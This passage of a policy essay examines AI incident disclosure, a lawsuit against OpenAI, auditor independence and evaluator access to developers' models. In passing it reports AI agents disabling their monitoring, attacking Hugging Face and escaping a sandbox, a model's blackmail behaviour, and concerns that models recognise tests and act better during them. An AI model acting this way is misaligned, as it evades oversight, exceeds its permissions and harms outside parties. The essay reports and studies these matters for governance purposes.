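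### What other developers could learn from the suit

A cautious lawyer at another company could conclude from the suit that it is better to say less. OpenAI published the finding that agents inside the company could switch off their monitoring. Outsiders would probably not have known this otherwise, and it is now evidence for the state. OpenAI also gave investigators the figure of 80, which then made headlines around the world.

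But the suit also shows the danger of disclosing too little. If OpenAI had published all the incidents, Bonta could not have contrasted 80 with 27. The gap may have an innocent explanation, such as most of the unpublished incidents being trivial or still under review. OpenAI made that harder to argue on 16 September, when it published a framework for disclosing incidents. In it, OpenAI promised to err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain", as quoted in Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*.

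The lesson a developer takes will probably depend on whether it expects the facts to come out anyway. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, five days before OpenAI announced its part in it, so OpenAI had little chance of keeping the attack secret. A developer in that position loses little by publishing a full account early. If a failure happens entirely inside the company and has no outside victim, the developer gains much more from silence, and readers need the report more because nobody else can write it.

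The deception claim gives developers another reason to promise less. But vaguer assurances would not protect them from the nuisance claim, which concerns the testing itself. A company that admitted in advance that its sandboxes might fail could even strengthen the nuisance claim against it by showing that it knew about the danger.

The case could bring out facts that OpenAI has not volunteered. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents, might produce a fuller account of what happened. Myrow adds that this depends on the two sides not settling before trial.

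### Making admissions less dangerous

SB 53's good-faith exception covers false statements, so it does not protect a developer whose truthful admission of a failure is quoted in a lawsuit over that failure. The exception also applies only to SB 53. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state must prove that a company's statements were likely to deceive, but not that the company meant to deceive anyone.

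Aviation law offers more direct protection. The US National Transportation Safety Board publishes a report when it investigates a crash, but federal law forbids anyone to use the report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. Victims can still sue and prove their case from other evidence. A legislature could similarly protect a developer's published account of an AI incident. However, the Board is independent of the airline, whereas a developer would be writing about itself and could try to shield its most damaging facts by putting them in the protected document.

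Confidential filing, which SB 53 already uses for incident reports, spares a developer bad publicity and helps private plaintiffs less than public filing would. But the Act doesn't bar the state from using a report against the company that filed it. OpenAI disclosed the 80 incidents to the Attorney General's office, which then sued the company. Some reporting systems avoid this problem by having one body collect reports and another enforce the rules. American pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the information. The aviation regulator generally doesn't punish an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days.

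Attorney–client privilege already gives companies another way to keep parts of an investigation private. If a developer's lawyers direct an internal audit to give legal advice, the company may be able to withhold the resulting communications from a court. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that privilege protects what employees tell the company's lawyers but not the underlying facts, so a plaintiff could still ask an engineer whether an AI agent escaped.

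Privilege may encourage a company to look for problems, but it also discourages the company from sharing them, because showing a privileged report to outsiders can end the protection. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023), based on interviews with more than 60 people who deal with data breaches, found that lawyers often told technical investigators not to put recommendations in writing, or to write no report at all, which left engineers with less to learn from. An AI developer that ran its incident reviews this way would have little to report in its next system card.

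Some American states have created a special privilege for environmental audits, beginning with Oregon in 1993. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opposed these laws because they could hide evidence of pollution from the public. It preferred to reduce fines for companies that reported their own violations.

### Lower fines for companies that report themselves

Kaplow and Shavell (1994) analyzed such discounts in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*. Suppose the fine for a violation is $1 million and the state catches 20% of violators. A violator that keeps quiet pays $200,000 on average. If the state charges $190,000 to companies that confess, every violator does slightly better by confessing. Breaking the law still costs about as much as before, so the discount hardly weakens deterrence.

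The state saves work as well. Suppose 100 of 500 companies have broken the law, and the state investigates a random fifth of all companies. Without the discount, it carries out 100 investigations and finds about 20 violations. With the discount, all 100 violators confess, and the state investigates a fifth of the remaining 400. It now carries out 80 investigations and knows about all 100 violations, so it can also make sure the companies fix them. It still has to investigate, because companies confess only if they might otherwise be caught.

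The example leaves out publicity and private lawsuits. Suppose these would cost an AI developer another $2 million whenever a violation became public, either because the developer confessed publicly or because the state caught it.

| Developer's choice | Expected fine | Expected publicity and lawsuits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | $0.2 million | $0.4 million | $0.6 million |
| Confess publicly, with the fine waived | $0 | $2 million | $2 million |
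| Confess confidentially, with a fine of $0.5 million | $0.5 million | $0 | $0.5 million |

Even if the state waives the fine completely, the developer does not report its failure publicly, and it would do so only if the chance of being caught were above two-thirds. If it can report confidentially, the state can fine it up to $0.6 million and still get a report. A discount on SB 53's fines would therefore probably achieve little by itself, because a $1 million fine is small compared with what a lawsuit could cost OpenAI. Confidentiality would do more to encourage reporting, but the public would not learn about the failure.

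### What happened when the EPA tried it

The EPA has offered such a discount since 1995 under its Audit Policy. If a company finds a violation through its own systematic checks, reports it within 21 days and normally corrects it within 60, the agency waives the punitive part of the fine. A company that found the violation by chance can still get 75% off. Both may have to pay back any money they saved by breaking the law. The policy excludes repeat offences, violations that caused serious harm, and those that a regulator or another outsider had already found. According to the EPA, about 670 organizations had reported violations at more than 2,700 facilities by October 1999.

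*Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) compared facilities that had used the policy with facilities that had not. Facilities were more likely to report themselves if they had recently faced enforcement, and if they had legal immunity for violations they disclosed. This fits Kaplow and Shavell's theory, in which the discount works only when combined with a real threat of enforcement.

*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) compared facilities that had reported themselves with similar ones that had not, before and after the reports. Regulators shifted enforcement away from the facilities that had reported themselves, and those facilities improved both their compliance and their environmental performance. The regulators' trust seems to have been justified. But the facilities had chosen to report, and some may have been planning to improve anyway, which this kind of comparison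 can't fully rule out.

*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010) followed industrial facilities under the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Facilities that had promised to police themselves were more likely to keep that promise if regulators watched them closely, and less likely if they had poor compliance records. A penalty discount for self-reporting may therefore do least for the developers that outsiders worry about most.

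Companies also reported mostly minor violations. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared the violations companies reported under the policy with those the EPA found itself. The self-reported violations more often involved missing paperwork and less often involved emissions. An AI developer offered similar terms might report late filings but not a model that disabled its monitoring.

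The Hugging Face attack would not have qualified for a reduced penalty under the EPA's terms, because the victim found it first. The terms would suit failures that a developer discovers itself and that harm nobody outside the company, which are the ones it can most easily hide. SB 53 has no comparable reduction. If California added one, it would also need some way to find such failures without the developer's help, because otherwise a developer that kept quiet would face little risk of a penalty.

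### Bad news that helps to sell the model

Some alarming results are good for a developer. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, an essay from around the time of OpenAI's o1 model, the policy writer Anton Leicht argues that both evaluators and developers gain from dramatic findings about what a model can do. Journalists and social media users spread such findings, so an evaluator that produces one gets attention. The developer benefits because a model that can scheme or plan a cyberattack must be very capable. The developer can promote these findings by choosing what to feature in its system card and how to give evaluators access to its models.

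Leicht distinguishes a model's capabilities from its propensities, meaning what it is likely to do without special prompting. He thinks the incentives favour research on capabilities, because the public pays little attention to exact rates. A headline about scheming is almost as good if the model schemes in 1% of runs as in 50%. The headlines about Claude's blackmail fit this description, since they left out both the 84% rate and the conditions that produced it.

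He also expects readers to become used to alarming results. If a developer publishes a frightening finding, releases the model anyway and nothing bad happens, sceptics can cite the episode when the next warning comes. He proposes that evaluations should lead to clear recommendations about release, and should separate present dangers from signs of where the technology is going. This would make a false alarm easier to identify, but an evaluator that recommended against a release might not get access to the next model.

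Leicht offers an argument about incentives and does not measure how often developers exaggerate. Developers also have reasons to play down some capabilities. A result above a threshold in a safety framework can require expensive safeguards or delay a release, so the best result for marketing would look impressive but stay below the threshold. OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices make biological weapons described such a result, though that doesn't show OpenAI chose the wording for this reason.

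Dramatic findings benefit a developer when they make its model look powerful. The developer has much less reason to publicize findings that make its own work look careless, such as a safeguard that failed, a test that staff skipped or an alert that nobody read. Some customers will want to buy a model if they read in its system card that it can find unknown software flaws, but few will be attracted by a disclosure like Anthropic's that Mythos 5 gives worse answers to people who talk about suicide.

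An incident can produce both kinds of finding, and the developer can choose which to emphasize. OpenAI described the Hugging Face attack as "an unprecedented cyber incident, involving state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", according to Mint. In his complaint, Bonta instead blames OpenAI's decision to test dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and he dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. OpenAI also acknowledged that its safeguards had to improve and published technical reports on the attack.

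The complaint also alleges that on 20 September an agent escaped its sandbox during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. According to International Business Times UK's account of the allegations, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before a human reviewer stepped in. The escape is evidence of the agent's ability, but the delay is another embarrassing detail because it reflects on the company's procedures.

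## Does it matter who chooses and pays the auditor?

Illinois will require large AI developers to undergo a yearly audit from 2028, and each developer will choose and pay its own auditor. An auditor that reports too many problems may lose the client, so it has a reason to be lenient. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from an experiment with pollution audits in Gujarat, a state in western India.

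### The Gujarat trial

Since 1996, factories in Gujarat that could pollute heavily have had to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution regulator. The factory hires an audit firm, which visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the wastewater and boiler exhaust, and reports to the factory and the regulator. The rules looked strict. The regulator could close a factory that submitted no audit and ban an auditor that filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

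*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably making up readings instead of taking them.

The researchers worked with the regulator to test an alternative on 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 factories under the ordinary system and randomly chose 233 for new rules, which applied to the 2009 and 2010 audits:

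- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
- A central pool paid auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These repeat readings are called back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

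Near the end of the trial, the colleges also back-checked some factories under the ordinary system without warning the auditors, so the researchers could compare false reporting in the two groups.

| Measure | Ordinary audits | Audits under the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Soot and dust readings just under the legal limit (75–100% of it), according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| The same, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
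| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |
| Average gap between auditors' readings and back-checks, in standard deviations | −0.30 | −0.09 |

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported only 7% of soot and dust readings as over the limit, but 59% were over it in the back-checks. Auditors also reported readings just under the limit for some factories that were far cleaner, probably because writing down a passing number was cheaper than measuring.

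The new rules changed how individual firms reported, rather than simply attracting more honest firms. In 2010, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that the share of readings reported as within the limit was 18 percentage points lower at factories under the new rules.

About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new rules than at those in the ordinary group. A few very dirty factories in the ordinary group account for part of this difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if their readings are capped. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest factories made nearly all the cuts. These factories had the most to fear from an honest report, since the regulator threatened closure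 or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% where it was less than 1.5 times. A more honest AI audit would likewise probably change a developer's behaviour only if a bad result had serious consequences.

The trial tested the four changes as a package because there were too few factories to test each one separately, but there are some clues about two of them. Auditors' pollution readings at factories under the new rules rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began. Audit firms that had recently been back-checked also became more accurate with their ordinary clients, perhaps because they realized those readings might be checked too. The researchers have no similar evidence about random assignment or central payment alone.

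They argue that the parts depend on each other. An auditor could keep the higher fee and still invent the readings if there were no back-checks, and a reputation for leniency would still attract clients if auditors were not randomly assigned. The trial therefore strongly supports the whole package but only weakly supports any proposal that copies one part of it, such as a central fund.

Gujarat's regulator found the results convincing enough to adopt most of the package. According to 3ie (2019), a funder of the research, the regulator approved random assignment, set fees and rechecks by academic auditors in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015. But the trial lasted only two years, and auditors might in time learn to collude with the people who check them.

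### Credit ratings and car inspections

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans into collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) and sold slices of them to investors. The bank paid a rating agency to judge how safe each slice was. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) compared the ratings of 916 CDOs with the results of the agency's own statistical model. When the ratings departed from the model, they favoured the banks 84% of the time. On average, the adjustments added 12 percentage points to the share of a CDO rated AAA, the top rating. For the fifth of CDOs that did worst in the model, that share rose from 43% to 69%.

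CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades, a pattern that Griffin and Tang also reported in the published version of their paper in 2012. This suggests that the adjustments were mistakes and didn't reflect real strengths that the model left out. It doesn't suggest that the agency's analysts made them to please the banks.

*Rating Shopping or Catering?* provides more direct evidence of commercial pressure. It found that agencies adjusted their ratings upward when a competitor used more lenient assumptions. AAA slices rated by both Moody's and S&P also defaulted more often than slices rated by only one of them. If banks had just been choosing the better of two honest ratings, the slices with one rating should have defaulted more often, because the other agency might have refused to rate them AAA. The agencies seem to have lowered their standards to keep the business.

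Shopping for a favourable opinion can cause harm even if every auditor is honest. Suppose a developer's safeguards are borderline, and each of three auditors has an independent 40% chance of approving them. A developer that can ask all three and publish only one opinion has a 78% chance of getting at least one approval.

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2009) mathematically models a market in which sellers of investments pay for their own credit ratings. In the model, two competing agencies can serve investors worse than one, because the seller can buy only the more favourable rating. Agencies also inflate ratings more when more investors take them at face value. The paper proposes making sellers pay before they learn the rating and publishing every rating an agency produces. California's SB 813 similarly forbids payment that depends on the result of an AI audit, but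 a developer can still hire a more lenient auditor next time.

Car inspections resemble AI audits more closely than CDO ratings do in one way, because a driver with a dirty exhaust simply wants to pass and mostly harms other people, whereas investors who bought bad CDOs lost their own money. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million emissions tests at more than 11,000 facilities. Facilities with more competitors passed a larger share of vehicles and were more likely to lose a customer whose vehicle they failed. Areas with many facilities may differ in other ways, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that competition caused the leniency.

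Evidence from Chile makes a causal link more likely. Barahona, Montero and Skorin, in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets with Externalities*, found that vehicle inspectors began to misreport as soon as they had to compete. Giving each local market to a single company reduced approval rates and led to large, permanent cuts in vehicle emissions. Companies still competed to win each market, and service did not get worse.

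Inspectors who can adjust results can undermine a stricter limit. Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, found that when a state tightened its emissions limits, over half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately. Owners could hardly have repaired that many vehicles so quickly, which suggests that inspectors adjusted the results. If a state set a stricter safety threshold for AI models, auditors who wanted to keep their clients could do the same.

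### How an honest auditor can become biased

Auditors in Gujarat who wrote down readings they had never taken knew they were lying. People who evaluate AI models are less likely to invent scores, but they have to make many judgments that could reasonably go either way, such as whether they tried hard enough to draw out a model's abilities, whether an odd answer shows deception or confusion, and whether a failure belongs in the summary.

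In 2006 Don Moore, Philip Tetlock, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman argued that conflicts of interest often affect such judgments without the auditor noticing, a process they called "moral seduction". People who would benefit from a conclusion look harder for evidence that supports it and are quicker to find fault with evidence against it. The bias can also grow over time. An auditor who accepts a doubtful practice one year will find it harder to object the next, because objecting would mean admitting an earlier mistake.

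Penalties for false reports do little about this kind of bias, because the auditor believes the report is true. Duflo and colleagues cite earlier work by Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. They present their trial as a test of whether better incentives can overcome such ties. Better incentives largely did so in Gujarat, but an instrument there could measure the correct value, so the trial is much weaker evidence about judgments that no instrument can check.

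AI evaluators depend on developers for access to models as well as for money. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators have said to her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." An evaluator that takes no fees can face the same pressure if its next project depends on early access to a model. Its staff may call a result "notable" instead of "concerning" without consciously thinking about access.

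### Should AI auditors compete for clients?

Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed in 2023 that governments license private organizations to regulate AI companies. The nonprofit Fathom has promoted a similar plan, in which a government sets safety outcomes and licenses "independent verification organizations" to check whether developers achieve them. A developer that volunteers for certification gets some protection from lawsuits. A verifier whose clients fall short of the standards can lose its license.

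Supporters hope the verifiers will compete to find better and cheaper ways to measure safety. Governments often lack the staff to write detailed technical rules for AI, and such rules would soon be out of date. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, also argues that the arrangement would separate technical findings from political decisions about what to do with them.

In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy analyst Keller Scholl objects that a verifier's customers are the developers, who want certification to be fast, cheap and undemanding. A strict verifier would lose business to a more lenient one, just as a bank could take its CDOs to another rating agency. Some of the developers' own customers might also prefer light checks, because they would bear only part of the damage from a disaster. The rating agencies were government-certified too, and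 Scholl points out that any penalties came years later and never threatened their survival.

The proposal's main answer is that a bad verifier loses its licence. For catastrophic risks this is a weak threat, because disasters are rare even when oversight is poor. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1% under a strict verifier and 3% under a lenient one. The chance of five years without a catastrophe is then 95% under the strict verifier and 86% under the lenient one. A government that looked only at outcomes would usually see no catastrophe under either, so it would do better to check the verifiers' work directly. Hadfield and Clark's version would also let verifiers penalise developers, a power Scholl says Fathom's version lacks, but a verifier that used it could drive its clients away.

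One proposal for credit ratings was to assign agencies at random. Scholl argues that random assignment would remove the competition that is supposed to improve AI testing. That seems too pessimistic, since auditors can compete for something other than the client's approval. Auditors in Gujarat couldn't choose their clients but could earn more by being accurate. A government could also hold a contest every few years and give the winner exclusive responsibility for certain developers, much as Chile did with vehicle inspections. Either approach would need a good measure of an AI auditor's accuracy, which nobody has yet.

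### Paying and assigning auditors differently

A pooled fund would stop any one developer from cutting off an auditor's income. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggests that companies contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, and estimates that each leading company would contribute $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and choose the assessors, with advice from industry and civil society. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Anthropic and Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists support pooled funding, and that Siegel-Singh wants governments to contribute too.

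The fund would depend on only a handful of companies. If five developers each gave a fifth of the money, any of them could threaten to withdraw 20% of the budget. A compulsory levy would remove that threat, but developers could still pressure evaluators by restricting access to their models. Philanthropic donations, which already support some evaluators, can replace developers' fees but bring pressures of their own.

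If a regulator assigned the auditors, developers could no longer choose lenient ones, and a reputation for leniency would be worth much less. Assignment was feasible in Gujarat, which had 42 audit firms in the trial's first year and more volunteers than it needed. The firms all measured the same pollutants with standard methods. AI evaluators, however, are few and specialized. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) gives METR, Apollo Research and Irregular as examples, and each is known for a different kind of test. A regulator that needed an expert on deceptive behaviour might have only one or two candidates, so random assignment would change little.

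A newly assigned evaluator also needs time to learn a developer's systems. Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major model releases at about 110 days, so an evaluator that spent its first three months learning would be ready only shortly before the next release. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year when auditors have a lot to learn about a client.

A fixed term of, say, four years would give an evaluator time to learn. If the developer couldn't dismiss the evaluator during the term or reappoint it afterward, the evaluator would have less reason to please the developer. Capping the length of the relationship isn't enough. Gujarat already had a three-year cap when auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit, because a factory could still drop a strict auditor early and hire another. There are also so few AI evaluators that frequent rotation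 would waste scarce expertise and soon bring the same organizations back.

### Limits on other business

An auditor that sells other services to a client has more to lose by criticizing it. The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned millions in consulting fees from Enron, and Koivula and Tlaie say Andersen ignored signs of fraud to keep a valuable client. US law now restricts which other services auditors can sell to the companies they audit.

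*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends similar protections for AI. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, and people moving between developers and auditors in either direction would have to wait before starting work. Standard contract terms would make it harder for companies to shop for a friendly auditor. Several of the paper's many contributors work for evaluators, which could gain business from more auditing, though these rules would also restrict them.

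Rules against conflicts of interest would make qualified auditors harder to find while the field is small. Many of the people who know how to test advanced models learned to do so at the companies they would audit, and some still own shares that they can't easily sell. A strict ban would exclude them, while a weak one would leave them with a stake in the result. Letting former employees audit only developers in which they hold no shares would partly solve the problem, but a bad report on a competitor could still make their own shares more valuable.

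### Checking the auditors

Congress created a nonprofit board in 2002 to oversee the American accounting firms that audit public companies. The board decides which firms may audit, investigates poor work and imposes fines. A similar body for AI could punish an auditor that knowingly hid a failure, though the penalties would have to be large enough to deter it. Scholl notes that the accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of only $745,000.

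The overseer could also use back-checks, in which a second team repeats some of the evaluator's tests, chosen at random. If the evaluator ran 20 tests on a model and reported three of the results too favourably, a team that repeated four tests would have a 51% chance of picking at least one of those three. The second team would need the same version of the model and the same tools, so the developer would have to keep copies of both.

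Pollution readings are easier to back-check than AI evaluations. The colleges in Gujarat could measure at the same outlet with the same equipment, and a large gap between their reading and the auditor's was a good reason to suspect the auditor. Two honest AI teams can get very different scores because one is better at eliciting a model's abilities, as METR and Anthropic did on the AI research tasks described earlier. An overseer could repeat a standard test with fixed settings, but to check judgments about deception or the quality of a safeguard, it would have to review the first team's records and reasoning.

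Back-checks also require a second group of experts. In Gujarat, these experts came from colleges that did not audit the factories in the trial. For AI, the British and American government institutes could do the back-checks, since they already test models and don't compete for audit fees. Experts are scarce, and checking a sample of the evaluators' work would require fewer of them than having the institutes audit every developer themselves.

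### Auditors inside the company

Large companies usually have internal auditors, who check how the business manages its risks and report directly to the board of directors. Gomez and colleagues examine how an AI developer could set up such a team. The EU's Code of Practice already requires each signatory to make someone responsible for assuring the board that the company is managing systemic risks properly, but the company can choose who that is.

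Internal auditors could see information that a developer would hesitate to show outsiders, including records of how staff use unreleased models. They could also work all year instead of only before a release. Separating them from the people who build and sell models may make their judgments more accurate, even though the same company pays everyone. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Griffin and Tang of a rating agency in which the staff who monitored existing collateralized debt obligations judged them more accurately than the staff who rated new ones for clients.

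A developer could set up this kind of audit sooner than most of the others. Gomez and colleagues estimate that governance checks, such as whether the board receives bad news or whether staff can override a safety decision, need little specialized AI knowledge. An experienced bank auditor could do much of this work. Testing the models would still require scarce specialists, whom the company could hire from outside for particular audits.

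Reporting to the board protects internal auditors from the managers they criticize, but not from pressure by a board that wants to release the model. The risk of such pressure is greater if a founder dominates the company. Internal auditors also normally have no duty to tell the public what they find, so a developer could receive an excellent report on its failures and leave all of them out of its system card.

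## Who decides what an outside evaluator may see and publish?

An evaluator that takes no money from a developer still needs things only the developer can provide, such as an unreleased model, records of its training, and permission to publish findings. In autumn 2026, developers and evaluators argued publicly over who should control access and publication. By November, Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to very different terms.

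### Pressure without payment

The nonprofit evaluator METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though developers give it access to their models and free use of them. Developers can therefore respond to a harsh report by withdrawing access, but not by withholding a fee.

The risk of losing access affects even an evaluator that cares only about safety. Suppose an evaluator expects to carry out ten more assessments at a developer, each about as useful as the one it is writing up. If blunt wording adds a 20% risk that the developer shuts it out for good, the evaluator loses two future assessments on average. Unless the blunt wording is worth more than that, the evaluator does more good by softening it. This reasoning applies even if the developer never makes a threat.

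In early 2026, METR assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company provided its most capable internal model and a wide range of confidential information. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its confidential information METR could disclose. METR then wrote a public report that did not need any company's approval. It calls this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, under which it had to submit some reports for approval.

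METR also says that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". A company could leave silently, for any reason, at any point before it approved the use of its information. If a fifth company had received a damaging private report and left, readers, as in Dye's model, could not have distinguished it from a company that never took part.

Companies could also redact or anonymize any confidential information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing text highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgment it admits was subjective. It says the companies removed some interesting details that supported its main claims, and that the report does not note these removals.

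METR acknowledges that its need for good relationships with the companies influenced what it wrote. It challenged relatively few redactions, tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. If an evaluator is stricter with unflattering claims than with flattering ones, its report will be slightly too favorable, even if each cut is defensible. Avoiding comparisons also means that a company that supervises its agents better than its rivals do gets no credit for it.

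METR stands by its conclusions. One reader commented under the report that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". That may have changed in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and OpenAI needed credible outsiders to investigate.

METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, carried out that investigation. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that the researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the researchers had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had much worse judgment than human researchers.

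OpenAI redacted confidential information from the researchers' report. The researchers also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. But they acknowledged that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

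### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has also reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, and these reviews show that an evaluator can depend on a developer and still criticize it. The earliest, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR read the unredacted report and an unredacted draft of a review by one of Anthropic's internal teams. It also saw sample data from earlier tests, questioned staff in writing and in interviews, and asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report.

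Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions. METR considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether the company's stated reasons were sound, whether it had balanced them fairly against the public interest, and whether the missing text mattered to any disagreement. METR found the redactions small and justified. Most of them covered details of training that could help competitors.

Two redacted items affected METR's assessment. One was an estimate of how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, had gone into Opus 4, and the other was a description of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR agreed that both should stay secret but recommended that Anthropic summarize them. The public report now mentions that METR saw them, so readers know that an outside evaluator has seen the undisclosed estimate and still agrees with Anthropic's conclusion.

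METR disagreed with Anthropic mainly about whether Opus 4 could hide bad intentions. Anthropic argued that the model could not reliably conceal its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that a model might not need to write down simple reasoning about harmful goals, so Anthropic's tests might miss it. METR still considered this unlikely and agreed that the overall risk was very low.

An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version lists 3 and 9. Anthropic dealt with many of the original issues between the two versions, though some issues in the published version are new. Because METR published both counts, readers know that Anthropic's first draft was weaker than its final report.

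In March 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. It published separate reviews of two versions of the report and recommends that readers use the review of the earlier version, which is the one it first received. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. Its main concern was that the model might have recognized Anthropic's tests and behaved better during them. METR also found minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed. It said it was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence that nobody can have before a release.

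Anthropic made five redactions and labelled four as protecting intellectual property. METR (2026) pointed out that one of the four contained no intellectual property, though Anthropic had accurately described it as commercially sensitive. METR considered the labels broadly appropriate, and thought that disclosing any of the five passages would have done Anthropic some harm while adding little to the public's understanding of the risk.

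METR was much more critical in May, when it reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on AI systems automating AI research. METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, its wording, and METR's own earlier research showing that people answer such questions badly.

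This time METR had no specific redactions to comment on. But Anthropic's report relied heavily on evidence the public could not see, including internal tests and the full survey results, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out. A developer can therefore avoid comments on its redactions by never putting the sensitive evidence in the report.

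Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than any other evaluator. In this case at least, an evaluator did not lose its access over a harsh public review.

### From approval rights to embedded evaluators

OpenAI's older contracts gave evaluators far less freedom. OpenAI published illustrative excerpts in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). An evaluator had to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything. Confidential information included the outputs of unreleased models, the evaluator's own work and the terms of the contract. Under this wording, an evaluator needed OpenAI's permission both to publish a bad result and to tell readers about the approval requirement.

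OpenAI said it checked publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and cited reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular published after its review. Those examples show that it approved some reports, but not how many others it blocked or changed.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for evaluators to be embedded inside AI developers and allowed to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, takes this as a promise to give evaluators the same access as employees. The White House Accord that both companies signed later that month includes independent evaluation but does not specify how it should work.

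The companies were less generous in the negotiations that followed than in their pledges. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, Anthropic's position seemed to have changed in its talks with some evaluators. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but it kept the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. Anthropic was describing its current talks, so its reply doesn't contradict the account of the earlier ones.

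On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff company laptops, office space and internal tools comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three tiers of evaluators:

- In the lowest tier, evaluators such as SecureBio carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- In the middle tier, they receive more information and can publish without approval.
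- In the top tier, where METR is so far the only member, they also get access like an employee's.

Anthropic compares METR's role to that of government examiners who work permanently inside large banks. Unlike a bank, which can't choose its examiner, Anthropic decides which evaluators enter each tier. Anthropic can still block reports from evaluators in the lowest tier, and those that hope to move up have a reason to please the company.

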